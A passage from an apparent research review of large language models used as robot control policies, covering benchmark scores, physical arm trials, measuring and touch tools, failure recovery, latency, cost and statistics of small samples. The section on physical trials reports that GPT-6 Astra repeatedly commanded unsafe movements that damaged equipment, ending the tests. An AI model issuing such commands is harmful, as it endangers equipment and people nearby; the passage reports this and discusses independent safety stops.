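Depth readings help with judging distance, but the high score on RoboMME came without any. The harness instead gave Astra the camera's exact position and optics. With these, a pixel determines a straight line from the camera into the scene, and if the object rests on a table of known height, the point where the line meets the table gives the object's position. This calculation doesn't work for a mug handle or a held object, whose height is unknown. Espinola and colleagues' prompt for LIBERO-10 gave no camera positions,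 and several models wrote afterwards that they wished they had known such details from the start.

Limits on the length of an attempt affect models unequally. LIBERO-10 allowed 80 replies and 900 control steps per attempt, or 45 seconds of movement at 20 steps a second. At high effort, Argon hit a limit on replies, spending or output in 41 of its 100 attempts, and Astra in 3. Argon might therefore have scored above 43% with larger limits.

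Undershooting made these limits tighter, because the arm covered on average only 64% to 72% of the commanded distance. If each command covers 68% of what remains, a reach of 30 cm leaves 9.6 cm to go after the first command, 3.1 cm after the second and 1 cm after the third. A model that doesn't check the arm's position after the first command will close the gripper before it reaches the object. Checking and correcting the shortfall takes three replies for a single reach.

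Giving Astra a demonstration lowered its success rate in one study and raised it in another. Zhang and colleagues showed it one successful demonstration from a different layout of the same task. On 340 matched attempts, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with a demonstration made of pictures and gripper poses, and to 12.9% with one described in words. In Liu and colleagues' tests of Next-Manip, a demonstration cut down to its key moments nearly tripled Astra's success rate. A trimmed example may make it clearer which parts of the movement to adapt, but the two teams also used different tasks and software, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

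A model's success at stacking bowls can depend heavily on the details of the simulated task. On RoboDojo's version, Astra's partial-credit score was 66.5, higher than that of any of the four strongest policies. On RoboColiseum's, all four language models, including Astra, scored zero because they repeatedly failed to grip the rim and ran out of steps.

### What simulators leave out

Benchmarks usually pause the simulation while the model responds, as Berman and colleagues and Jedlicki and colleagues did. Jedlicki and colleagues' episodes needed an average of 9.5 calls at 18.3 seconds each, or nearly three minutes of waiting. On RoboColiseum, Astra took 32.5 minutes on average for a set of ten tasks that mostly involved picking up one object.

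Forces are harder to simulate than geometry. In RoboColiseum's model of cloth, the robot's hand moves the fabric, but the fabric's resistance doesn't act on the arm, so a snagged towel wouldn't slow the arm or pull it off course as it would in reality. The developers also adjusted friction and other properties to make simulated objects move like recorded ones. This reduced the error for a kettle and a sponge, but increased it for a box of chewing gum in some versions of the simulator.

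Yin and colleagues compared simulated and real scores on 22 combinations of robot and task and found a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that a task that is hard in the simulator is usually hard on the real robot, but weaker evidence of how high the real scores would be. If a system scored 20%, 50% and 80% on three tasks in simulation and 10%, 25% and 40% on the real ones, the correlation would be 1 even though every real score was half the simulated one. The 22 combinations also cover only a small part of what the benchmark tests.

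Automatic scoring can be too lenient or too strict. LIBERO ends an attempt and counts it as a success as soon as the goal condition holds, so a robot that would have knocked the mug over while backing away still passes. RoboMME can be stricter than the instruction. In the task that accounts for 23 of Astra's failures, the robot has to move a cube the way a video demonstrates, and the check for pushing requires the gripper to be open at the end. In all 23, Astra declared the task finished with the gripper still closed, and in 11 of them it was still holding the stick it had pushed with. A person watching might have passed some of these attempts.

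A collision in a simulator does no physical damage, whereas Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on physical robots after Astra's commands damaged equipment. The benchmarks are also public. RoboDojo's tasks and descriptions were online before the tests, so Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that Astra had learned from material about them.

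## Trials on physical robots

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on the physical half of RoboDojo but stopped the tests after equipment was damaged. The model had repeatedly commanded unsafe or physically unreasonable movements, though nobody was hurt.

The team kept records of 33 trials across 12 tasks and three kinds of arm. Astra fully succeeded in one, stacking bowls. It earned partial credit in four more and scored zero in the other 28, although the recordings often show the arm reaching for, gripping or carrying an object. On the full set of 18 tasks, a robot policy called OpenWAM-α had succeeded in 24.4% of attempts and π0.5 in 12.8%. Those figures are a poor comparison for Astra, because its 33 trials are what remained after a safety stop, with some tasks appearing once, others four times, and six missing. The team's impression was that Astra understood the tasks more reliably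 than it could carry them out safely.

Zhang and colleagues recommend independent safety checks and stopping mechanisms, so that safety doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Leet and colleagues completed 1,800 trials with two simple checks, the limits on the arm's range and on its travel per action. The two teams used different arms, so the checks may not be the only reason Leet's team completed its trials. Neither check accounts for obstacles, so an arm can crush a cup while staying within its permitted range.

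All the language models in these trials are multimodal, like those in the simulated benchmarks.

### Nine models with 40 actions each

Leet and colleagues chose six RoboDojo tasks: stacking bowls, storing objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of them in several configurations, and gave each configuration 20 trials per task. The models received three camera views and readings from the arms' own sensors. A trial ended when the model declared the task done, gave up, caused a hardware fault or reached 40 actions.

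Each task was scored in steps. In the safe task, each of the three objects put inside was worth 25%, as was closing the lid. A trial kept the score for the highest step it reached, even if the model later undid that step. GPT-6 Astra graded the trials from video, including its own. Its grades could have favored its own trials, though a Google model got the top score.

Gemini 4 Argon averaged 48.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.13 points behind. When the team resampled its trial scores 20,000 times, Argon beat every earlier model in only 45% of the samples, so the trials don't establish which of the top two is better. Full completions were rare on most tasks.

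Much of the gap between the weaker and stronger models came from grasping. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its attempts and GPT-6 Sol in 59%, compared with 32% to 39% for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a model that misses 64% of the time needs 2.8 attempts per object on average, and one that misses 35% of the time needs 1.5. Claude Opus 5 missed only 33% of the time but took an average of 6.7 actions to position its gripper for each grasp, so six grasps would use up its whole allowance of actions.

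The stronger models were better at checking whether they had gripped a bowl. The bowls were wider than the gripper could open, so a model had to pinch the thin wall, and all nine models worked that out. But on a scale where 0 is closed and 1 is fully open, the gripper read 0.02 to 0.05 both when it held the wall and when it had closed on air. The only reliable check was to lift the gripper and look, which is easy to describe but harder to think of when the reading is ambiguous. Five models did this consistently, and each finished the task in at least 70% of trials. The other four often misread the number and re-gripped a bowl they already held, and none finished more than 25% of trials.

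Four of the five successful models (Astra, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Argon) scored zero at stacking bowls in RoboColiseum's simulator. They did better on the physical test, although physical tests are usually harder than simulated ones.

When a stronger model did badly on a task, it had usually made an error that it could not undo without human help. Models knocked objects off the table or bumped the safe shut before everything was inside, and Opus 5.5 squeezed the curved side of a pen lid and shot it out of reach. Apart from such accidents, the models rarely got stuck, and Leet and colleagues think allowing more actions would almost certainly have raised every model's completion rate.

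The best configurations of the nine models made 180 attempts to stand up two bottles. Six attempts stood up one bottle, and none stood up both. The bottles lay so far from the robot's base that the arm was nearly straight when it reached them, which left few ways to hold them. The gripper could also tilt only 0.6 radians (34°) either way, a total range of 69°, so tilting alone could not turn a lying bottle through 90° in one movement. The score therefore reflects the set-up as much as the models, although an able person might have dragged the bottles closer first.

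### A coding agent with two hours

*Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results with arms of the same make. In their trials, Astra ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and succeeded in 64 of 70 trials overall and in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task configurations. The team left out ordinary pick-and-place jobs because they posed little challenge.

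Astra could request pictures at any time, command a pose or joint angles, and write and run Python programs during the task. A wrist camera measured depth. Each trial could last up to 120 minutes, and people judged the outcome. The team later built a faster version, which groups several movements into one reply and reuses earlier measurements until something touches the object. The times and costs below are averages over successful trials only.

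| Task | Successes | Time | Cost | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble four pairs of parts | 8 of 10 | 37.2 min | $16.62 | 5 of 5, 7.6 min, $3.82 |
| Build a pyramid of blocks | 10 of 10 | 21.6 min | $11.69 | 5 of 5, 10.0 min, $4.19 |
| Build two towers | 10 of 10 | 20.6 min | $9.92 | 5 of 5, 6.6 min, $2.82 |
| Build a six-block tower | 9 of 10 | 28.2 min | $14.93 | Not tested |
| Turn six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 37.9 min | $21.07 | 5 of 5, 17.1 min, $7.52 |
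| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11.1 min | $8.24 | 4 of 5, 3.6 min, $1.69 |
| Fold a towel, one end after the other | 5 of 5 | 50.8 min | $24.14 | Not tested |
| Fold a towel, both ends together | 3 of 5 | 21.4 min | $7.46 | Not tested |

The assembly task is the most surprising, because precision was Astra's weak point in simulation. In the tightest pair, a pin 16.54 mm across goes into a tube with an 18.01 mm hole. If the two are parallel, the pin can be off-centre by up to half the difference, 0.73 mm. In the earlier example of the two-joint arm, a one-degree error at the shoulder moved the tip 7 mm, about ten times as far.

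In one run, Astra used measurements to position a pin over a hole. It wrote a program that took points from the wrist camera's depth image and fitted a plane to the surface of the pin it was holding. It then extended the program to estimate where the pin's tip was and what gripper pose would put the tip over the hole. The arm missed that pose slightly, the software reported the error, and Astra adjusted its request and continued.

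In another run, Astra located a part from two cameras. Their lines of sight should cross at the object, but measurement errors usually make them narrowly miss. Astra's program therefore found the point on each line closest to the other and took the midpoint as the object's position. Suppose the overhead camera's line runs straight down through x = 0.40, y = 0, and the wrist camera's line starts at (0.10, 0.004, 0.30) and runs in the direction (0.8, 0, −0.6), all in metres. The second line reaches x = 0.40 after 0.375 m, at (0.40, 0.004, 0.075). The closest point on the first line is (0.40, 0, 0.075). The midpoint is (0.40, 0.002, 0.075), and the 4 mm gap indicates how far to trust it. Text sources often explain this geometry, but Astra first had to pick the right pixel in each picture.

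Astra could also recover from accidents. When a tube fell over as the gripper released it, Astra picked it up again at a 15° tilt, lowered it upright and backed away to check whether it would stand. Planning and reasoning took 68% of the 48.6-minute run, and the robot's movements took less than a quarter.

Looking again during the task seems to have mattered a great deal. Jia and colleagues compared Astra with ASPIRE, a method in which the same model writes a program, refines it in simulation and on the physical robot, and then freezes it. The frozen program for the pyramid worked in 25 of 25 simulated trials but only 1 of 10 physical ones. For the four pairs of parts, it worked in 20 of 25 simulated trials and 0 of 10 physical ones. GaP, another method of this kind, failed all 25 of its trials on the physical robot.

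### Why one study reports 48% and the other 91%

The gap isn't due to the arms, and little of it is due to the models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were both in the weaker group in Leet and colleagues' trials. When Jia and colleagues gave them a shorter assembly task with two pairs of parts, each succeeded in all five attempts, taking 14 and 22 minutes on average.

Part of the gap comes from what the models had to work with. In Leet and colleagues' study, the models judged distances from camera pictures and had one tool for moving the arms. In the other study, depth readings removed a large source of error, and the programs did the arithmetic that turns a pixel into a position.

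Having more time also helped. Under a limit of 40 actions, each cautious look leaves a model with fewer actions for the task, while two hours allowed Astra to fail, check and retry. But the extra time can't be the whole explanation, since the faster version finished the four-pair assembly in 7.6 minutes on average and succeeded every time. Better tools seem to have replaced much of the trial and error.

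The tasks, number of trials and scoring also differed. Jia and colleagues designed most of their own tasks and, for the assembly, supplied a written guide to the steps and a video of a person doing it. They also placed the objects within the arm's reach, unlike the bottles in Leet and colleagues' study. They ran 5 or 10 trials per task, while Leet and colleagues ran 20. The 48% is a score for partial progress, whereas the 91% is a success rate. No team has tested these differences one at a time on a physical robot, so their separate effects are unknown.

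Later tests with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model that anyone can download, suggest that the set-up accounts for much of the success on easy tasks. Running on the team's own computers, the model packed four objects into a box in all five trials, as Astra did, but took an average of 582 seconds compared with Astra's 413.

### What twenty trials can show

Robocurve, where Leet and most of his co-authors work, had published an earlier test of Astra, *GPT-6 Astra on Robotic Manipulation*, in September 2026. According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese news article, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts to put a red block in a bowl, but in 2 of 20 attempts to press a round puzzle piece into its slot.

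Nineteen out of twenty sounds like 95% reliability, but twenty trials leave a wide margin. One standard way of finding the margin, the Wilson interval, collects every true rate p that would make the observed share unsurprising. For 19 successes in 20, the two ends of the interval satisfy

|0.95 − p| = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20)

where 1.96 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95% confidence. The solutions are p ≈ 0.76 and p ≈ 0.99. The block may therefore miss the bowl once in a hundred attempts or nearly once in four. For the puzzle piece, the same calculation gives a range from 3% to 30%. The two ranges are far apart, so the difference between the tasks is real even though neither rate is well known.

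Smaller samples give less precise estimates of success rates. A robot with a true success rate of 55% will complete five trials out of five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The 5 of 5 and 3 of 5 for the two ways of folding a towel could easily come from the same underlying rate, and so could the 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 at the top of Jia and colleagues' table. Their 64 of 70 is a more reliable average for these eight tasks, but it is weak evidence of how the robot would do on a different one.

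A factory may need 99.9%. To show that with 95% confidence, a robot must complete n trials without a single failure, where n is large enough that a robot with a true rate of 99.9% would manage it less than 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

That is about 3,000 perfect trials, and one failure raises the number to about 4,700. At the faster version's 7.6 minutes and $3.82 per assembly, 3,000 trials would take 16 days nonstop and cost about $11,500, and someone would have to take the parts apart and scatter them again each time. None of the language-model studies here ran nearly that many trials. Their results can show that a model can do a task or that it is unreliable, but not that it is reliable enough to run unsupervised.

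Public demonstrations are weaker evidence still, because nobody counts the failures. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes one of the best known, in which an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The result was very good after five attempts. Unlike most demonstrations, this one showed every attempt, and the sequence suggests that Astra improved by looking at its own work.

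Artificial Analysis also tests language models on physical arms in its own laboratory. It released a preview of that work, AA-Robotics v0.1, in October 2026, a month before its simulated humanoid benchmark. The simulated scenes have different rooms and lighting, and arranging that variety around a real arm would take a lot of work.

### Delay and cost

Williams thinks Astra pauses far too long between movements for most robotics tasks. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told him that the model had shocked roboticists but was "not very useful" at present.

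A conveyor belt shows how much the pauses matter. If a block travels at 10 cm per second and the model needs 5 seconds to answer a picture, the block has moved

10 cm/s × 5 s = 50 cm

by the time the arm receives its command. Jia and colleagues' gripper opens 9.55 cm, so around a 5 cm block it has about 2.3 cm to spare on each side, and the belt covers that distance in 0.23 seconds.

The model could aim ahead, since the belt's speed is steady. But a 5% error in the estimated speed puts the gripper 2.5 cm off after 5 seconds, which is too much, and if the reply takes 6 seconds instead of 5, the block moves another 10 cm. A π0.7 policy that observes the scene again every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds has to anticipate only 3 to 5 cm of travel. In separate tests on a Franka arm and a humanoid, Zhang and colleagues' operators noted that when the situation was changing, Astra sometimes described the right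 correction too late to make it.

Preparing the movement in advance avoids the delay, as it did for the simulated piano. Jia and colleagues' Astra threw objects into a target area in 9 of 10 trials by first working out how the arm should swing and when the gripper should open. The method fails when the movement depends on what happens along the way. According to Huxiu's article, an attempt to have Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 Hz lasted five seconds because the model couldn't keep up.

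Slow replies can also harm the robot. In Leet and colleagues' trials, Gemini 4 Argon sometimes took so long to reply with an arm stretched out that the arm overheated and the trial ended early. A motor has to keep pushing against gravity to hold an arm still, so it generates heat for as long as the model takes to answer. The torque it needs grows with the horizontal distance of the arm's weight from the joint, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the torque, so doubling the distance quadruples the heat. A harness could avoid this by folding the arm in before each long wait, though this would add movement.

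Faster configurations cost more. The table gives the average time and price per completed step for some of Leet and colleagues' configurations, including time and money spent on failed attempts.

| Model | Time per completed step | Cost per completed step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, fastest service | 1.1 min | $4.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.7 min | $1.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary service | 1.9 min | $1.67 |
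| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 min | $0.38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 8.5 min | $0.97 |

The model with the best score was also the slowest. The fastest took more than a minute for a step that a person does in a couple of seconds, such as putting one object in a safe. At $4.51 a step, the whole safe task would cost about $18. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) gives a price of about $5 for one episode with Astra on another two-armed robot.

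Both figures are falling quickly. From models released in early July 2026 to those released in early September, the best speed in Leet and colleagues' tests rose by a factor of 4.4 and the lowest cost fell by a factor of 6.2. A line fitted to the record scores doubles every 54 days. In late November, however, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an index of robot benchmarks, described robots as slow and most real-robot tasks as unsolved.

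Cheaper and faster replies would still leave the problem of Astra's size. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that the model is far too large to run on board a robot. A robot that depended on it would probably still need its own small model for when the internet connection drops.

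## What vision, planning and feedback each contribute

The physical trials differed in too many ways for their scores to show which part of a system contributed most to its performance. Comparisons on a single robot are more informative, as are ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system and leave the rest unchanged. The general-purpose models in these tests are all multimodal.

Toropov compared three ways of using GPT-6 Astra on one two-armed robot at Toloka, a data vendor, with the same robot controller throughout. In the easier test, the robot had to put the only object on the table into the only container. In the harder test, it had to find a named object among three and put it in the correct one of two containers. Each test had 20 fixed scenes.

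When Astra wrote a control program in advance, the robot succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes and 30% of the harder ones. The program was good at finding the right object with SAM 3, a model that outlines named objects in images. Most failures came from cases the program didn't cover, such as the awkward shape of a clamp. When Astra had to pick ready-made motions from text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of the easier scenes, and Jev, a classifier model, succeeded in none. When Astra controlled the arms directly from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of the harder scenes.

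The gap between 18 successes in 20 scenes and six is too large to be luck, but it doesn't show how much vision alone contributed. Direct control also freed Astra from a fixed list of motions and presumably let it correct movements that had gone wrong.

### Depth and measurement

Zhou and colleagues varied what Astra knew about distance. They chose four difficult tasks from LIBERO-Plus and made 40 attempts under each condition.

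| What Astra received | Success rate | Actions per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Colour pictures | 47.5% | 34.6 |
| Colour pictures and the cameras' positions and optics | 60.0% | 26.3 |
| The same, with an instruction to estimate depth before acting | 62.5% | 28.9 |
| Colour pictures and an exact depth map | 67.5% | 24.2 |
| Colour pictures and a tool that returns the 3D position of any chosen pixel | 60.0% | 27.0 |

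Each attempt counts for 2.5 points here, so the smaller differences mean little, and even the 20-point gap between colour pictures and the depth map might be chance. However, the drop in the number of actions also suggests that the depth map helps. In one attempt without depth data, Astra reached too far towards a drawer handle and drove the arm into the corner of the cabinet. In three examples where it had to estimate depths itself, its average error was 1.9 to 3.8 cm. Errors that large are too big for a gripper with about 2 cm to spare on each side of a block.

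The single-pixel tool gave exact positions, but Astra did no better with it than with the camera details alone and used more tokens than in any other condition. Astra had to choose which points to query, whereas a depth map also covers the surfaces around the target, such as the corner of a cabinet.

In *Robo-Harness K1*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a larger set of measuring tools. A model could use software to outline an object, measure the position of a point or suggest ways to grasp something, and the software tracked marked points as the arm moved. It returned results as numbers and as labels on the camera images. On 60 test cases from LIBERO-PRO, the tools raised Astra's success rate from 63.3% to 93.3%. They raised that of Gemini 3.7 Flash, a weaker model, from 16.7% to 71.7%, which is higher than Astra's rate without them.

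Gemini's trouble without the tools was mostly spatial. In one attempt, it named the right bowl and plate, then swept the gripper across 14 cm in six commands while trying to centre it over the bowl. Li and colleagues then removed one group of tools at a time. Gemini made up to 30 attempts per condition on each of two benchmarks.

| Tools available to Gemini | LIBERO-PRO | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
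| All | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| No depth or shape measurements | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| No object outlines, and no grasp suggestions, which depend on them | 50.0% | 13.3% |
| No marked points | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| No grasp suggestions | 60.0% | 13.3% |

Success fell whichever group the team removed, although different outcomes in three attempts could change a success rate by ten points. On LIBERO-PRO, the marked points mattered most. Gemini never called the tracking tools itself, but the software updated the points automatically. Without the points, each measurement went out of date as soon as the arm moved.

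Better measurement explains only part of the gains, because the grasp suggestions come from a separate learned model, which adds some skill. The simulator's depth readings were also exact. On a physical arm with depth cameras, Gemini completed eight of nine trials with the tools and one of nine without them, though one of the trials included outside help.

The tools also help only if the model can use them well. Qwen3.5-9B, a small multimodal model, never succeeded with them until the team trained it on 107 of Gemini's successful attempts, after which it succeeded in 44.2% of attempts from new starting positions. A copy trained on the same attempts without the tools, which wrote its movements as text based on colour images, succeeded in 4.7%.

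### Touch

Cameras can't show much of what happens between the fingers and an object. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, measured how much touch information helps in one simulated task, pushing a tube into a slanted hole. Astra received pictures of the soft pads on the gripper's fingertips, along with numbers for how deeply the tube dented them and which way the markers on them shifted. It succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts with this information and 31 of 100 without it.

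Touch improved how Astra retried. In one failed attempt without touch, it pressed down, pulled back and pressed again at nearly the same angle. With touch, it tried moving almost straight down and then to the left, backing off both times when the pads deformed. When it tried moving to the right, the markers shifted less, so it kept going.

Touch should help most with insertion. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* covers 19 simulated tasks, most with ten attempts each, and Astra had one to three demonstrations of each task in its prompt. Touch raised the success rate on six tasks, lowered it on four and made no difference on nine. The average rose from 76.3% to 93.8% on the UniVTAC benchmark, but only from 80.6% to 81.8% on OpenViTac. OpenViTac provides a wrist camera in every task, while UniVTAC provides one in only two of its eight, so a close-up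 view may provide some of the same information as touch. A close-up view can also make touch unnecessary in a task meant to test it. Astra sorted rough objects from smooth ones perfectly without touch because the difference was visible.

Touch sometimes misled Astra or used up too many of its actions. In one attempt, it mistook a heavy block for a light one because the pads showed little sideways strain. In another, it spent so long comparing cans that it chose the right one only at action 370 of 400 and ran out of actions before it could move the can.

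The form of the touch signal also mattered. Zhou and colleagues ran five UniVTAC tasks, with 100 attempts per condition. Astra succeeded 14% of the time with colour pictures alone and 30% when it also had pictures from the touch sensors. Replacing the touch pictures with text that gave a figure for the force in each direction raised success to 50%, and providing both forms did no better (48%). With touch but no camera pictures, Astra succeeded 16% of the time. These scores are far lower than those of the 19-task study, perhaps because that study supplied demonstrations and used a different mix of tasks.

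A text-only model could read the same force figures. Touch is as valuable for precise contact as Brooks expects, but Astra learned to use it from a few demonstrations, without the large collection of touch recordings that he considers missing. All three studies used simulated sensors, which may be cleaner than real ones.

### Planning in small steps

*Show-Harness* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) limited the model to small named movements. On physical arms, Gemini 3.1 Pro could move the gripper one step left, right, forwards, back, up or down, open or close it, or declare the task done. Software turned each name into motion. A step was 2 cm when the target was in the wrist camera's view and 4 cm otherwise. Gemini succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts to put an object on a plate, across five kinds of object ranging from a banana to a chess piece.

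Before the arm moved, Gemini wrote a list of stages, such as grasping, lifting and releasing, each with a condition it could check in the pictures. Without this list, its success rate fell from 96% to 60%, and the gripper often dragged the object towards the plate without lifting it. A model that chooses one 2 cm movement at a time seems to need a written plan, even though Gemini would probably have answered correctly if asked whether lifting comes before carrying.

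Smaller steps let the gripper get closer to its target but use more moves. With steps of length s, the gripper can always get within s/2 of a target along each axis, so 4 cm steps can leave it up to 2 cm off and 2 cm steps up to 1 cm off. Reaching an object 30 cm forwards, 20 cm to the left and 20 cm down takes 35 steps of 2 cm, out of an allowance of 50 for the whole task, or about 18 steps of 4 cm. In the tests, an arm that used only small steps tended to run out of moves, and one that used only large steps tended to overshoot. For stacking blocks and inserting pegs, Chen and colleagues cut the step to 1 cm, and success rose from 60% to 82% with the same model and commands.

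Gemini did nearly as well when the team replaced words such as "left" with arbitrary symbols but explained what each one did. Without the explanations, it had to work out the symbols' effects by trying them. It got 23.3% of them right and completed one attempt in 20.

Gemini's instructions also included handwritten rules, such as moving left if the object appears left of the gripper in the wrist camera's image. The high success rate is therefore good evidence that a model can judge relative positions and follow a procedure, but weaker evidence that it could have devised the procedure.

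Zhou and colleagues compared ways of giving Astra a plan on five LIBERO-Plus tasks, with 50 attempts per condition. Astra succeeded 64% of the time with no example, 64% with frames from a video of a successful attempt, 78% with a written description of the steps, and 86% with the frames, the description and the recorded movements together. The gap between 64% and 78% could be chance, but a written description seems at least as useful to Astra as video frames of the same task.

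A list of steps is not enough when one movement limits the next. In one simulated task, Astra opened a drawer and then couldn't reach the bowl behind it. On a physical arm, it picked up a block but turned its wrist as far as the joint allowed, so it couldn't put the block in a cup. To test for this problem, Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-GeoMotion, a set of 36 simulated scenes with simple goals and awkward geometry. In some scenes, the robot has to turn a long bar to get it through a narrow gap. Astra succeeded in 4 of the 36 scenes (11.1%) without demonstrations and in half of the scenes when given demonstrations.

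### Failed actions and recovery

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined individual actions in Astra's attempts at 12 benchmarks. With each command, Astra wrote a note of what it intended, such as closing the gripper around the purple block. A critic, also Astra, then compared the note with pictures from before and after the action, judged whether the action had succeeded and classified any failure.

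Astra might judge its own actions too leniently, so the team had people label 400 actions. Astra agreed with them on whether an action succeeded 79% of the time. It passed only 7% of the actions they judged to be failures, the lowest share of any critic tested. Agreement rose above 90% when the labellers reviewed the disagreements, but this time they saw Astra's explanations, which may have swayed them.

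Of the successful attempts, 49.8% contained at least one failed action. Astra completed 75.1% of attempts with no failed actions, 40.3% of those with one or two, and 13.3% of those with three or more. Later actions made up for 57.7% of the failures, either directly or by another route. In one attempt, Astra failed to grasp a ball inside a cup, then lifted the cup with the ball still in it.

How often Astra recovered depended on what had gone wrong.

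| Type of failure | Share of 12,163 failures | Recovered by the end of the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper misses or loses the object | 54% | 63.7% |
| The arm bumps or displaces something | 22% | 59.1% |
| A held object or contact misses its target (alignment) | 16% | 35.7% |
| A movement stops short | 6% | 68.2% |
| A tool touches its target without the intended effect | 2% | 29.6% |

Of these failures, 82% came from RoboDojo, so the shares mostly describe that one benchmark. Alignment errors accounted for 75% and 86% of failures on the two touch benchmarks in attempts without touch. More time did little to correct these errors, since the share recovered barely rose after 30 further actions.

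Three in five grasp failures happened as the gripper closed. Typically the gripper pinched only a rim or an edge, or closed just beside or above the object. In another 9.5%, Astra kept lifting or carrying after losing the object.

Choosing the wrong object or order accounted for only 0.2% of failures, but Du and colleagues judged this against Astra's own note rather than the task. If the task calls for key 3 and Astra writes that it will press key 7 and does so, the action counts as a success. The figure shows that Astra's movements go to the object named in its note, but it gives little evidence that the note names the right object.

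Chen and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by removing it, which gives stronger evidence of causation than counting recoveries. Their software detected when the gripper had closed on nothing and sent Gemini back to the grasping stage. Without this check, success fell from 96% to 72%.

Recovery matters more as tasks get longer. As an illustration, take a task of 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and assume that the steps are independent and that any failure left uncorrected ruins the task. The chance of completing it is

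0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the robot repairs 57.7% of its failures, only 42.3% of them still do harm, and the chance becomes

(1 − 0.05 × 0.423)²⁰ ≈ 0.65

With the 35.7% recovery rate for alignment, it would be 0.52.

Real failures are not independent, and RoboDojo's results allow a rough check of the formula. Astra took about 50 actions per attempt, about one in ten actions failed, and it recovered from 57% of the failures. The same formula gives a success rate of (1 − 0.1 × 0.43)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.11, but Astra succeeded in 22% of attempts. One reason is that failures come in runs. A gripper may miss the same block three times, and one good grasp then makes up for all three misses. Dependence can also lower the success rate, because a robot that knocks over a tower makes every later step harder.

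### Physics, localisation or the interface

In ordinary pick-and-place, most of the remaining errors seem to come from poor 3D localisation. About a third of the failures that Du and colleagues counted came from grippers closing in slightly the wrong place. Li and colleagues' measuring tools greatly improved the performance of both Gemini and Astra without changing either model.

Some errors that look like poor localisation or poor physics come from the interface. Gemini, for example, stacked blocks better when the step was shortened to 1 cm. In the 19-task touch study, Astra failed in one attempt to plug in an HDMI connector. It recognised that something was blocking the plug but was unsure which direction an axis in the touch picture represented. It tilted the plug one way, then the other, and used up all 600 actions. Explaining the axis in the prompt might have helped, as explaining the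 symbols did for Gemini.

Localisation and the interface don't explain every failure. Even with an exact depth map, Astra failed about a third of Zhou and colleagues' LIBERO-Plus attempts. With Li and colleagues' tools, Gemini stacked cubes in every attempt on three kinds of arm, but it completed only 60% of nut assemblies on one of them and 5% of handovers between two arms. In one failed attempt to place a plate, its late corrections covered only 26% and 10% of the commanded distance, and the plate stayed 6.7 cm out of line. The tools reported the error each time, but Gemini kept sending small corrections until time ran out instead of trying another approach.

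Such failures are somewhat better explained by a lack of experience in turning knowledge into a workable sequence of motions than by missing knowledge of physics. Astra often described the obstacle correctly and then chose a poor movement. Demonstrations, which contain examples of movement rather than physical laws, raised its success rate on LIBERO-GeoMotion from 11.1% to 50%. Pikus and colleagues' model likewise made sound plans before its simulated practice, which mainly improved its movements. The exceptions are judgements such as the weight of a block, where Astra misread the physical evidence.

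For a text-only model, localisation errors seem the easiest of these to reduce, because software can supply positions and forces as numbers. But someone or something still has to decide what to measure. Gemini chose what to measure from camera images, which a text-only model could not process.

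## Robots at work outside the laboratory

Jia and colleagues' 64 successful trials with GPT-6 Astra total about 30 hours, which is how long a factory robot on ten-hour shifts works in three days. Reports from factories, warehouses and homes can therefore reveal problems that laboratory studies rarely do, such as wear and rare faults. But most of the figures come from the robots' manufacturers, which seldom publish how often a person had to step in.

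Such work is also rarer than sales suggest. Robot makers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but about 70% of them went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres, according to an estimate by the market researcher IDC cited in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026).

### Loading sheet metal at BMW

In 2025, the Californian company Figure put its humanoid robot Figure 02 to work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture, three at a time, for ordinary industrial robots to weld. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives totals of more than 1,250 hours and 90,000 parts. BMW Group gives the same totals, which makes them more credible, though BMW doesn't say whether it measured them itself.

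Figure set three targets. A full cycle should take 84 seconds, including 37 for loading. All three parts should be in the right place in more than 99% of cycles. Nobody should have to pause or reset the robot during a shift. The company didn't publish how close it came to any of them, but the totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts per load, 90,000 parts are 30,000 loads, and 1,250 hours are 4.5 million seconds, so

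4,500,000 s / 30,000 loads = 150 s per load

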